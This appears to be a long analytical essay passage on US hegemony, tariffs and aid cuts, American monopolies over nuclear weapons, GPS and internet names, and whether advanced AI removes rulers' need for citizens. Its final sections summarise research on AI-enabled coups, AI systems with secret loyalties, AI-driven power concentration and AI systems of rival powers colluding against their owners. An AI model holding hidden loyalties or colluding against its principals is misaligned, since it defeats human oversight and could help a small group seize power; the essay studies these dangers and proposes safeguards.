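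The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs in February 2026. Trump immediately imposed a temporary 10 percent tariff under a different law and began to prepare longer-lasting ones. *Trump's New Tariffs* (Froman, 2026) reports that by July the tariffs he had imposed or planned on almost all major trading partners were close to their original level. The administration justified the newest ones by accusing other countries of tolerating forced labour. Japan was among the countries that objected, and Australia's trade minister called the new tariffs "completely unjustified" (Associated Press, *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor*, 2026). Australia has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2005.

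Walt says that Americans who buy imported goods pay most of the cost of Trump's tariffs, although foreign sellers sometimes bear the cost when a large country imposes a tariff. If he is right, the tariffs serve neither foreigners nor most of the American public, and the gains are mainly the concessions Trump can extract by threatening to impose them.

The cuts to aid did more harm. President John F. Kennedy created the US Agency for International Development (USAID) in 1961, partly to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in poor countries, and the agency continued for more than thirty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid. In March it announced that it had cancelled 83 percent of the agency's programmes, and in July it moved the rest to the State Department.

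Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that cuts of this size, if they continued, would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million among children under five. The projected total comes from a statistical model, ranges from about 8 million to almost 20 million, and will be too high if others replace much of the money. Counting the actual deaths will be difficult because the administration also ended funding for household surveys that many poor countries use to measure child mortality.

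Britain cut its aid budget in the same period, and its government said it needed the money for defence while Russia threatened Europe. If the necessity claim is right, a threatened state should behave this way. The Trump administration gave a different reason in its order freezing aid, saying that the people and organisations who ran foreign aid were not aligned with American interests.

### Is the United States now a predatory hegemon?

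Walt argues that it is. All great powers try to get the better of their rivals, but in his account a predatory hegemon does the same to its allies and cares most about gaining more than they do. Suppose that under one agreement the United States would gain 5 and an ally would gain 8, while under another the United States would gain 2 and the ally would lose 3. A predatory hegemon prefers the second, although it would gain more from the first. Walt's evidence includes the tariffs, Trump's doubts about defending allies that do not pay enough, and his threats to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

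White House spokesperson Anna Kelly defended the policy in August 2025, saying Trump's deals were making conditions fairer for American farmers and workers, bringing in trillions of dollars of investment and ending wars. Walt replies that most of those wars continue and that the investment falls far short of trillions. He expects the strategy to work for a time and then fail as other countries find more reliable partners. In *Some Thoughts about Power*, Preble agrees that a state using its strength recklessly will meet resistance.

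Toro Hardy, a commentator, considers Walt's description "totally accurate" but doubts that "hegemony" is the right word. He thinks Trump sided with Russia and China in wanting to destroy the liberal international system. A state that abandons the common rules is no longer a hegemon in the sense of one that sets and enforces them, even if it is still strong enough to frighten its neighbours. The label has also become useful to China, where Global Times (2026), a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, published a series of articles on American "predatory hegemony".

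Walt describes the United States as a benevolent hegemon towards its close allies during the Cold War, a careless one after 1991 and a predatory one under Trump. By his account, these allies did best when the United States had a powerful rival, so his history does not support a simple link between security and good conduct. In much of the rest of the world, however, Cold War rivalry gave the United States reasons to install and protect dictators.

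### China, domestic politics or one president?

If competition with China had caused American demands on allies, those demands should have grown roughly in line with Chinese power. But American policy changed abruptly in 2025, when China and Russia were about as strong as they had been in 2024.

| | Biden administration, 2021–January 2025 | Second Trump administration, 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
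| Steel from European allies and Japan | Let in a quota free of the earlier tariff | Raised tariffs again |
| Foreign aid | Remained the largest donor | Closed USAID |
| Best chips for China | Tightened controls | Allowed some sales, then closed some loopholes |
| Chips for other countries | Issued a worldwide licence rule | Dropped most of its country limits, later added licences for five countries |

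Judging by the table, the president seems to have mattered more than the rivals did. Walt agrees. He attributes the strategy to Trump's transactional view of every relationship, and says more experienced advisers held Trump back in his first term. The Biden administration was not always generous to allies either. In 2022 it gave tax credits to buyers of electric cars built in North America, which helped American industry compete with China but angered the European Union and South Korea. Rivalry may have made both parties somewhat more selfish, but it does not explain why one was so much harsher towards allies.

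Trump also seems to act as if he believes he is secure. According to Walt, he thinks the United States has enormous and lasting power over nearly every country, and he has compared it to a department store from which everybody wants something. If rulers behave better when they feel secure, this confidence should have made him more generous. But countries that depended on American protection faced demands for money, while China, the country best able to retaliate, got some of the mildest treatment. China controls most of the world's supply of refined rare earths, metals that many industries need. Trump suspended the trade war with China and dropped a plan to punish its main intelligence service for spying on American officials. In November 2026 he suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips to China in order to avoid a "blow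 up" with Beijing.

Domestic politics explains part of the change. Voters put Trump back in office, although Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) describes the tariffs as unpopular at home. The Supreme Court ruled that he had used the wrong law, but this delayed him by a few months while he turned to others. Many members of Congress want stricter controls on chips for China, so Congress's check on the president pushes towards more rivalry.

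These explanations overlap. Walt thinks that the United States opened global markets after 1991 in ways that sped up China's rise and provoked the backlash at home that helped elect Trump. If he is right, a period of secure American power contributed to both China's rise and Trump's election. A defender of the necessity claim could reply that fear of decline also affects elections, because voters who think their country is losing choose leaders who promise to take more from others. The next administration will be a better test because it will probably face the same rivals.

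None of this explains why the two rivalries affected allies so differently. During the Cold War, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan and opened its own market because it feared poor and divided countries would turn communist. Its main allies are now rich and do not want to join China, so a US government may think it can press them without losing them. Even so, tariffs on Japan and Australia are the opposite of what Gowa's theory predicts for a state worried about rivals.

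### A second power to turn to

A rival can still help smaller states by offering them an alternative. Suppose trade with the United States is worth 100 a year to a small country, and that without it the country would be left with 20. The United States can then demand up to 80. If China offers trade worth 60 in its place, the most the United States can demand falls to 40. But finding new customers takes time, so the Chinese offer might be worth only 30 in the first year, which would put the limit at 70. A demand for 50 would succeed at first and fail later, which is roughly what Walt expects.

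Canada has tried to use this alternative. In 2024 it followed the United States in putting a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars, and China retaliated with tariffs on Canadian farm goods. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney went to Beijing and agreed to let in up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, while China agreed to cut its tariffs on Canadian canola. Canadian farmers gained, but part of that gain was relief from tariffs that the rivalry had caused. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Canadian goods if the deal went ahead.

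A distant rival may also give little protection against force. Venezuela had close ties with Russia and China, but neither prevented American forces from seizing its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

Governments that depend on aid have gained more clearly. In a 2017 study of African countries, the economist Diego Hernandez found that the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans when a country also received Chinese aid. With fewer conditions, a government can avoid unpopular economic programmes but also escape pressure to hold elections.

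Niger had coups both before and after rivals to the United States rose again. The officers who took power in 2010 held elections the following year, when Western donors had few competitors. In July 2023 generals overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The United States suspended most of its aid, but Russian military instructors arrived in April 2024, and a Chinese state oil company agreed that month to advance $400 million against future oil deliveries. American troops left by September. In March 2025 the generals' leader, Abdourahamane Tiani, took the oath as president for a five-year term without an election.

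## When one government controlled a technology: nuclear weapons, satellite navigation and internet names

The United States has controlled an important technology almost alone several times. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It later ran the satellite navigation system that most of the world came to use, and until 2016 it had the final say over the internet's central list of names. These cases are a closer guide than wars or tariffs to what might happen if one government controlled the strongest AI.

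However, a monopoly on a technology does not guarantee security. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, but its rival, the Soviet Union, had an army that could have overrun most of Europe.

### The offer to give up the bomb

In September 1944, ten months before the first nuclear test, the science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They suggested sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too primitive to catch up quickly, and a later war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), such confidence was one reason many officials saw little need to share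 control. Ikenberry's theory would predict this reluctance in a leader that expects to stay ahead.

In March 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed the most detailed American plan. Its consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would fail, because the same plants can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. They proposed a UN agency that would own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, while countries kept their power stations and laboratories. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would have a large head start.

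President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN, and Baruch changed it. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could block with its Security Council veto. He also wanted Soviet uranium surveyed first. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end and could keep making them until then. If the Americans pulled out halfway, they would have learned where the Soviet mines were and given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

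The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months and then punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet consent the plan had failed by early 1947.

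Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Any inspection of Soviet sites thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb. Papers from his files, collected in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, show that he followed the talks closely, though he did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to AI, suggests that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than narrower controls, such as those the International Atomic Energy Agency has applied since 1957.

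### Shutting out an ally

Rivalry with the Soviet Union does not explain why the United States also refused to share with Britain. British research had helped persuade the Americans that a bomb was possible, and British scientists worked on the wartime project. In 1943 the two governments agreed to pool their efforts and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. In 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed to continue "full collaboration" after the war. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about this second agreement.

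Truman signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When the British asked for help with building plutonium reactors, he replied that the promise covered only basic science. In August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which made passing on restricted nuclear data a crime punishable by death. The Americans considered that the law overrode the wartime agreements.

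Britain still had leverage because it was receiving half of the newly available uranium ore and the American programme was running short. A State Department memorandum, Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes the deal the two sides reached in January 1948. The United States got most of the ore and was no longer bound by the 1943 agreement, including the promise to ask for British consent. Britain got information in nine areas, though less than it wanted.

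British ministers had secretly decided a year earlier to build their own bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told them that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, but close cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellites and made the Americans feel vulnerable. A stronger rival therefore made the United States more generous to its ally. The first Soviet nuclear test had not had this effect, partly because a few months later the British exposed Klaus Fuchs, one of their leading nuclear scientists, as a Soviet spy.

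### Why the United States did not attack first

Several American generals wanted to use their country's nuclear monopoly to prevent a Soviet bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also called for threats of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The idea came close to official policy, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000). In 1947 a board reviewing the nuclear tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked this passage for Truman's attention, but he did not adopt it.

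His restraint is less impressive because an attack was unlikely to work. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the first Berlin crisis, gives the size of the arsenal.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total explosive power (megatons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Even these figures overstate what the United States could do. Until mid-1948 it had only 30 to 35 bombers able to carry the weapons, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* adds that a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble a bomb. Together, the crews could prepare two a day, so readying all 50 would have taken almost a month. In a practice attack in late 1948, bombers typically missed by about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb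 to destroy its target.

American planners also lacked good information about where the Soviet nuclear plants were. If the United States attacked, they expected the Red Army to conquer continental Europe within about six months, and perhaps in as little as two. They could not be confident of stopping the Soviet bomb without unacceptable losses, so the lack of an attack before 1949 is weak evidence of American good will. The Soviet army seriously restrained the United States even without nuclear weapons.

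Zaidi and Dafoe also mention a war-weary public that wanted soldiers home, and officials who underestimated Soviet progress. Truman's own views mattered too. According to *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein, a historian, argues that Truman was horrified by the bomb and kept it under civilian control to prevent its use. The bombing of Nagasaki seems to have surprised Truman, and the next day he ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his permission.

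The early 1950s are a better test of restraint, because the United States by then had hundreds of bombs and the Soviet Union had only a few. Calls for preventive war grew louder. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Truman refused to start one, and he did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. However, the Red Army could still have invaded Western Europe, so fear of the Soviet Union may again have helped to restrain him.

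This history gives each side some support. Losing the nuclear monopoly made more Americans want to attack, which is consistent with the necessity claim. But the only two nuclear attacks in history took place in 1945, when nobody could retaliate in kind.

The American nuclear monopoly may also have helped to keep the peace. The Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Iran in 1946 and gave up a request for an occupation zone in Japan. When an American and British airlift defeated its blockade of Berlin, the Soviet Union ended the blockade rather than start a war. Soviet leaders privately feared an American nuclear attack, though there is little direct evidence that this fear determined their actions in Berlin.

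### A free signal with a deliberate error

The Global Positioning System (GPS) began as an American military project. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and with four satellites it can calculate its own position and correct its clock.

In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people. President Ronald Reagan then promised civilians free use of GPS once it was ready. The promise came during the Cold War, when showing concern for airline passengers also made the Soviet Union look worse.

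Under a policy called selective availability, the satellites slightly varied the timing of the civilian signal to make it less accurate, while American forces could remove the error. Civilians got an accuracy of roughly 100 metres, which is about how far a timing error of a third of a microsecond shifts the measured distance. They soon got around this by using stations at known locations, which could measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of these stations, so one part of the government was paying to correct an error that another part had introduced.

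Clinton ended the policy of degrading civilian GPS signals from midnight on 1 May 2000, making civilian receivers up to ten times as accurate (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). In 1996, he had committed the government to doing this within ten years. His reasons included safer transport, scientific uses and business. He also said the change would have minimal impact on national security, partly because the United States had shown it could deny the signal to a particular region.

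American business had a lot to gain from GPS. A White House fact sheet, *President Clinton* (2000), put the market for GPS applications at $8 billion and expected it to double in three years. In 2019 the research institute RTI International estimated that GPS had brought American companies about $1.4 trillion in benefits since the 1980s, and that losing it would cost the country about $1 billion a day. In Olson's terms, the United States had an encompassing interest in the signal, because its own economy gained so much from a service everyone could use.

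The prospect of competition may have affected the timing. Russia had its own system, GLONASS, and by 2000 some receivers combined its signals with those of GPS, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000). But GLONASS was in decline because Russia could not afford to replace its old satellites. The European Union was considering a system called Galileo, and a more accurate free signal from GPS weakened the case for paying to build it. Galileo cannot explain the original decision, because Clinton made his commitment in 1996, before Galileo was proposed, but it more plausibly explains why he acted six years before the deadline.

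Other governments were still reluctant to rely on the American signal after it improved, because they had only a promise that it would continue, and the US government had just announced that it could cut off whole regions. The European Union approved Galileo in 2002, despite American objections that its signals would overlap with a new US military signal, so that jamming one would also jam the other. The two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004. Russia restored GLONASS by 2011, Galileo began services in 2016, and China completed its own worldwide system, BeiDou, in 2020.

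In 2007 the United States decided to build its next satellites without the ability to add the deliberate error. By then Europe was building Galileo, and degrading GPS would have pushed users towards Galileo. Competition is therefore a better explanation for why the opening became permanent than for why it began. Many phones now use all four systems, so their owners get a better position fix and depend less on any one government.

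### The internet's list of names

A computer looking for a French website first needs to know where to find the directory of names ending in .fr. It gets that location from the root zone, a short file that lists all such endings. Deleting .fr from the file could eventually make French addresses unreachable for anyone who relied on it. From 1998 a California non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), managed the file under a contract with the US Commerce Department. ICANN checked each proposed change, the department approved it, and the American company Verisign edited the file.

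The United States is not publicly known to have ever used this power to disconnect a country. One reason may be that the power was weaker than it looked, because network operators use the official root zone by choice and anyone can copy the file and run a different version. If Washington had deleted a country from it for political reasons, other governments could have told their networks to switch to another version. The same name might then have led to different places in different countries, which would have hurt American companies too.

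Washington did interfere in smaller ways. In 2005, after thousands of complaints, the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay creating an .xxx domain for pornography, which ICANN did not approve until 2011. The department also kept putting off giving up its own role. In 1998 it planned to hand over that role by September 2000, but in 2005 it announced that it would keep its authority over the root zone. It had no serious competitor at the time and little reason to hurry.

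Pressure increased in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. The spying made American control of any part of the internet harder to defend, even though it did not depend on the root zone. That October the heads of ICANN and other technical organisations called for a faster handover, and Brazil announced an international conference on how to govern the internet. Russia and China had long wanted governments to have more control, possibly through the UN.

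In March 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to give up its role in overseeing internet names, provided that no government or group of governments took its place. The condition suggests that the United States wanted both to keep its old promise and to stop its rivals from gaining control. CircleID's *NTIA to Allow IANA Functions Contract to Expire October 1* (2016) quotes a statement in which officials presented the handover as a commitment of three administrations, without mentioning how long the first two had delayed it.

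ICANN and Verisign tested the new arrangement for 90 days. Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop the handover in Congress (Henderson, 2016, *18 Years in the Making*), and four states asked a federal court in Texas to block it. Both attempts failed, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

The new arrangement faced a harder test after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domains from the root zone. ICANN refused because it considered itself a neutral technical body. Under the old system, the US government would have had to approve such a change and would have faced strong political pressure to support Ukraine.

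The United States kept other powers over internet names. ICANN is still based in California and subject to American law. Verisign, which runs the directory for .com, is an American company, so American courts can order it to hand over a website's name wherever the owner lives.

### What made sharing cheap

| | Nuclear weapons, 1945–1949 | Satellite navigation | Internet names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
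| Who could contest American control | Countries able to build a bomb | Countries able to launch enough satellites | Networks willing to use another list |
| What the United States did | Offered UN control on terms that kept its bombs until last, and shut out Britain | Gave the signal away, but with an error until 2000 | Rarely interfered, but delayed the handover |
| What changed under competition or pressure | An arms race, then renewed sharing with Britain | It opposed Galileo, then accepted it and gave up the deliberate error for good | It gave its role to a private body |
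| What it kept | Its whole arsenal | A military signal and regional jamming | Legal power over ICANN and .com |

The nature of the technologies seems to explain the United States' choices better than how secure the country was. It opened GPS and gave up control of the root zone when it was much more secure than it had been in the 1940s, which fits the idea that security makes an authority generous. But it had refused to help Britain build reactors even though Britain was an ally, and Reagan promised free GPS to the world in the middle of the Cold War.

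The United States could share GPS without teaching anyone how to build or control it. Extra users cost nothing, most of them could do little harm by knowing their position, and the United States could still block the signal in a war zone. Control of the root zone was even easier to give up, because the United States could hardly use its power to delete a country's domain. Sharing nuclear technology would have let other countries build weapons that could destroy American cities, and the United States could not have taken the knowledge back. Intelsat falls between these cases, since its members shared ownership and voting power as well as a service.

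An AI company that sells access over the internet is in some ways like the operator of GPS. It can let people use a model without giving them the weights, and it can cut off a single customer, which is far more precise than jamming a region. This control makes sharing less risky for the company, but customers have reason to worry about losing access, as Europe did with GPS.

AI lacks some of the features that made GPS easy to share. Every answer uses computing power, so foreign users may compete with domestic ones for scarce chips. A customer can use a model to find weaknesses in other people's software, or use its answers to train a competing model. Releasing a model's weights is more like publishing a bomb design, because nobody can recall the copies. Through its chip controls, the United States already treats computing power more like uranium than like a GPS signal.

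Zaidi and Dafoe point out another reason AI could be harder to share than the bomb. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security. AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful in a conflict, so a government in the lead may never feel secure enough to share it. But private companies develop most AI, many people know how to build it, and it is already valuable in many industries. This makes a monopoly harder to establish than in 1945, when one government owned the factories, employed the scientists and controlled much of the uranium.

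## Whether AI removes a ruler's reasons to serve the public

All the authorities described so far needed people. Kings needed farmers and soldiers, and the American government needed taxpayers and scientists even when it had no serious rival. If machines take over this work, rulers' past treatment of people may be a poor guide to how they will treat people they no longer need.

### The tax example with machines

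Olson's ruler takes half of any extra output, so he pays for whatever adds more than 2 units for each unit he spends. If schools and clinics add 3, he gets back 1.5 and gains 0.5. If machines then take over most of the work, a healthier, better educated population may add only 1 unit. He would get back 0.5 and lose 0.5, so he would stop paying for schools and clinics, however much his subjects value them.

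A longer reign would not change his mind, because he loses money on every unit he spends. A secure hold on power also protects his subjects' property less than it used to. In the original example, he preferred taxing them to seizing everything if he expected to rule for more than four years. If their work now yields only 2.5 a year in tax instead of 25, but their land and houses are still worth 100, he prefers taxing only if he expects to rule for more than forty years.

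Machines would also remove some of a ruler's reasons to treat people badly. Robinson's ruler refused a free road because it would help his opponents organise. A ruler with an army of loyal machines could let his subjects have roads, newspapers and universities, since none of these would threaten him. Leopold's agents forced the Congolese to work because they wanted rubber, and a ruler whose machines could collect it would not need forced labour. How such a ruler treated people would depend much more on what he happened to want.

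### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to democracies, markets and culture. It argues that people keep institutions working in their interest both by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and because institutions cannot run without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society whose institutions could run without people.

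Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. An industrial economy needs educated workers and a mass army needs motivated soldiers, which gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Even a totalitarian state needs guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Rulers of states funded by oil already depend less on their citizens. They hardly need to tax them, and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

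Companies also depend on people as workers and customers. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. If machines did nearly all the work, most income would go to the machines' owners, and companies would have little reason to make things for anyone else.

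AI could remove a ruler's reasons to serve the public without anyone planning it. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that lets machines decide, and a government that relies on human analysts and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they stop training for it, which makes the machines more necessary. In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but have little influence over the economy or the state. In the worse one, machines outcompete people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the world is very rich.

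The role of competition gives the necessity claim some support. A government without rivals could keep people in jobs that machines would do better, while a government under threat might lose a war by doing so. But a secure government would also have reasons to prefer machines. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if the government can control them, do not take bribes, build their own followings or challenge orders on principle. A secure government might therefore have no reason to keep people in its offices and army, even though it could.

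The state could tax the machines and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would only shift the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Suppose each citizen used to pay 5 a year in tax and now receives 20. Citizens can no longer put pressure on the government by refusing to pay tax, and it can now pressure them by stopping their payments.

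How much people would lose depends partly on how well votes alone can protect them. Rich democracies spend roughly 8 percent of national output on public pensions, mostly for people who no longer work and will not fight in a war. Retired people vote in large numbers, which suggests voting can protect people whose work the state does not need. But younger workers also support pensions, because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. If machines did all the work, there would be no workers to give everyone else this political support.

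Norway is another partial test. It was already a democracy when it found a large oilfield in 1969, and it has since saved much of the income in a public fund. This suggests that checks on government can survive a large source of income that needs few workers, if the checks exist before the income arrives. The test is only partial because the Norwegian government still taxes wages and needs people to run the country.

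### Taking power without soldiers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a more deliberate danger, *AI-enabled coups*, in which a few people use AI to seize power over a country. They consider it comparable in importance to the danger of an AI takeover, in which very capable AI systems pursue power for their own goals. The two work in much the same way, except that in a coup a small group controls the systems.

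People who plan a coup today need many others to cooperate. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, each with an 80 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If machines that always obey replace eight of them, the chance rises to 64 percent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described three ways in which AI could make a coup easier, and proposed safeguards against each.

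| Route | What it takes away | Proposed safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI loyal to leaders | Officials and soldiers who might refuse | Require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and let no military system answer to one person alone |
| Secret loyalties | The chance to notice in time | Let independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and stop insiders from tampering with models |
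| Exclusive access | Anyone else strong enough to respond | Give several independent bodies access to the best models, and disclose what the models can do and how the developer uses them |

A leader could openly install loyal AI and call it ordinary discipline, since officials and soldiers are supposed to follow orders anyway. A secret loyalty would be harder to discover, because a system could work well for everyone for years before favouring the person it secretly served. AI systems that helped build their successors could also pass the loyalty on. Exclusive access is dangerous even without deception, because a group with far better AI than anyone else could plan and develop weapons faster than others could react.

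Someone has to enforce these safeguards. A government can make a company accept auditors, but a head of government answers only to courts, legislatures and voters, who rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions. The safeguards need to be in place before machines that follow the head of government's orders replace those officials and soldiers, because afterward it may be too late to add a rule against replacing them.

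Davidson and his co-authors think that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI. 80,000 Hours warns that such a person could then use their advantage in AI to stay in power. That ruler would also depend less on the senior officials whose doubts, in Caplan's account, helped end earlier tyrannies.

### How likely is rule by a handful of people?

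*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought the first assumption 80 percent likely, and the second 60 percent likely if the first was true, would multiply the three percentages and get about 11 percent. That figure would not include the danger from AI that nobody controls.

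More than half of the 23 percent involves a head of government. In the two most likely routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. The routes for company leaders add up to only about 8 percent, mainly because their own governments could notice the danger and stop them.

These figures combine gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and their ranges are wide. Small differences in such inputs can change the result a lot. A route with four steps has about a 6 percent chance if each step is 50 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, and about a 13 percent chance if each is 60 percent likely. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because it comes with reasons that people can check. The total also does not measure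 how the 25 people would treat everyone else.

The AI researcher Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, took the threat from companies more seriously. In June 2026 the leading companies were within a few months of one another, but Cotra argued that a lead of this size could become a huge advantage in capability once AI did most AI research. For example, if a company with a three-month lead reached that point and its research then became twenty times faster, it would make five years' worth of progress at the old pace before the second company reached the same point.

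Everyone else might then need the leader's AI to protect them from that same AI. Cotra's example was having to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude", Anthropic's AI system. The police and the army would depend on one company, whose AI might be loyal to its chief executive. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the American armed forces.

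The two arguments differ mainly over whether a government would act in time. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. By that definition, a company whose software runs the army has little power over the state as long as soldiers can walk into its data centres and switch them off. Cotra's scenario requires the company to become strong enough to resist before the government notices or is willing to act. A reader of Cotra's essay thought the government was much more likely to take over the AI companies, partly or fully, and that the executive branch would then decide what their systems aim for. This would prevent a company from ruling, but it would make it easier for a head of government to do so.

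Cotra proposed two rules for preventing a company from gaining so much power. Companies would have to sell any model they used internally and train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would verify both. A duty to sell would prevent exclusive access, but it could give more people access to dangerous models, unless companies delayed using those models themselves. Training AI to obey the law would restrain a company better than it would restrain a head of government with a compliant legislature, who could have the law changed first.

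### Reasons it might not happen

Machines may replace people much more slowly than these arguments suggest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Forethought also considers it possible that bottlenecks will slow AI down and that governments will cope well with AGI. If that is right, workers should still receive around 60 percent of national income years after AI can do most office work, and governments should still get most of their revenue from taxing them.

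Rising wages would not be enough to show that a ruler will keep needing the public. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages first rise, while people do the tasks that machines cannot, and then collapse before machines can do everything. Soldiers and police are also a small part of the workforce, so a government could replace many of them while it still needed other workers. People could then still strike, but they would find it much harder to resist by force.

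Close competition between AI companies would reduce some of these dangers. If several companies have similar systems, none has exclusive access, and a government can buy from more than one. This argument will seem right if companies a few months behind the leader can still match its capabilities once AI does most of the research. Cotra doubted that anyone could keep several companies exactly level, and thought that a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe. The AI systems of rival powers might also work together against the people who own them.

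However, competition between companies does not make a government need its citizens. The public is no better protected when five companies sell machine soldiers to the same president than when one does. If competition makes the machines cheaper and better, the government may stop needing people sooner.

AI could also make it easier for the public to control its rulers. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a future in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which now takes time and expertise. He contrasts this with a surveillance state like the one in Orwell's *1984*. But Hadshar told Qureshi, in an interview for 80,000 Hours, that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed and might not carry over to AI. A leader with a vast AI workforce might bypass them. One response would be to give several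 branches of government the best AI, so that courts and legislatures could keep up.

The interview also raises the possibility that a small group makes policy while material benefits keep voters content. Elections would continue but decide little. Better information would therefore be only part of the answer, because citizens who catch a politician lying also need a way to punish the lie. Good evidence for this reply would be a case where a court or legislature used AI to uncover an abuse it would otherwise have missed, and the government obeyed its decision. To test how well auditors detect secret loyalties, researchers could plant some in test models and count how many the auditors find.

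Some people hope that rulers will look after the public because they want to, and AI might make this cheap. Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and spends 40 on keeping its people comfortable. If machines raise output to 10,000, the same standard of living costs only 0.4 percent of output, which even a mildly kind ruler might be willing to pay. It would cost more if people needed land and energy that machines could also use, and a ruler with dangerous rivals might think he could not afford it. People who want power also have good reason to appear kind, so a leader's promise would be much weaker evidence of kindness than giving up control of the strongest AI when nobody could force him to.

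Even well-meaning rulers may be wrong about what is good. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how many people should hold power if the aim is to get close to the best possible future. More powerholders bring a wider range of values, which lets them trade concessions and probably improves their thinking, but also makes conflict more likely. The paper puts the best number at roughly 10,000 to 1 million, assuming the powerholders differ as much as people picked at random. By this estimate, 25 would be far too few. The estimate leaves out other reasons to share power more widely, such as fairness.

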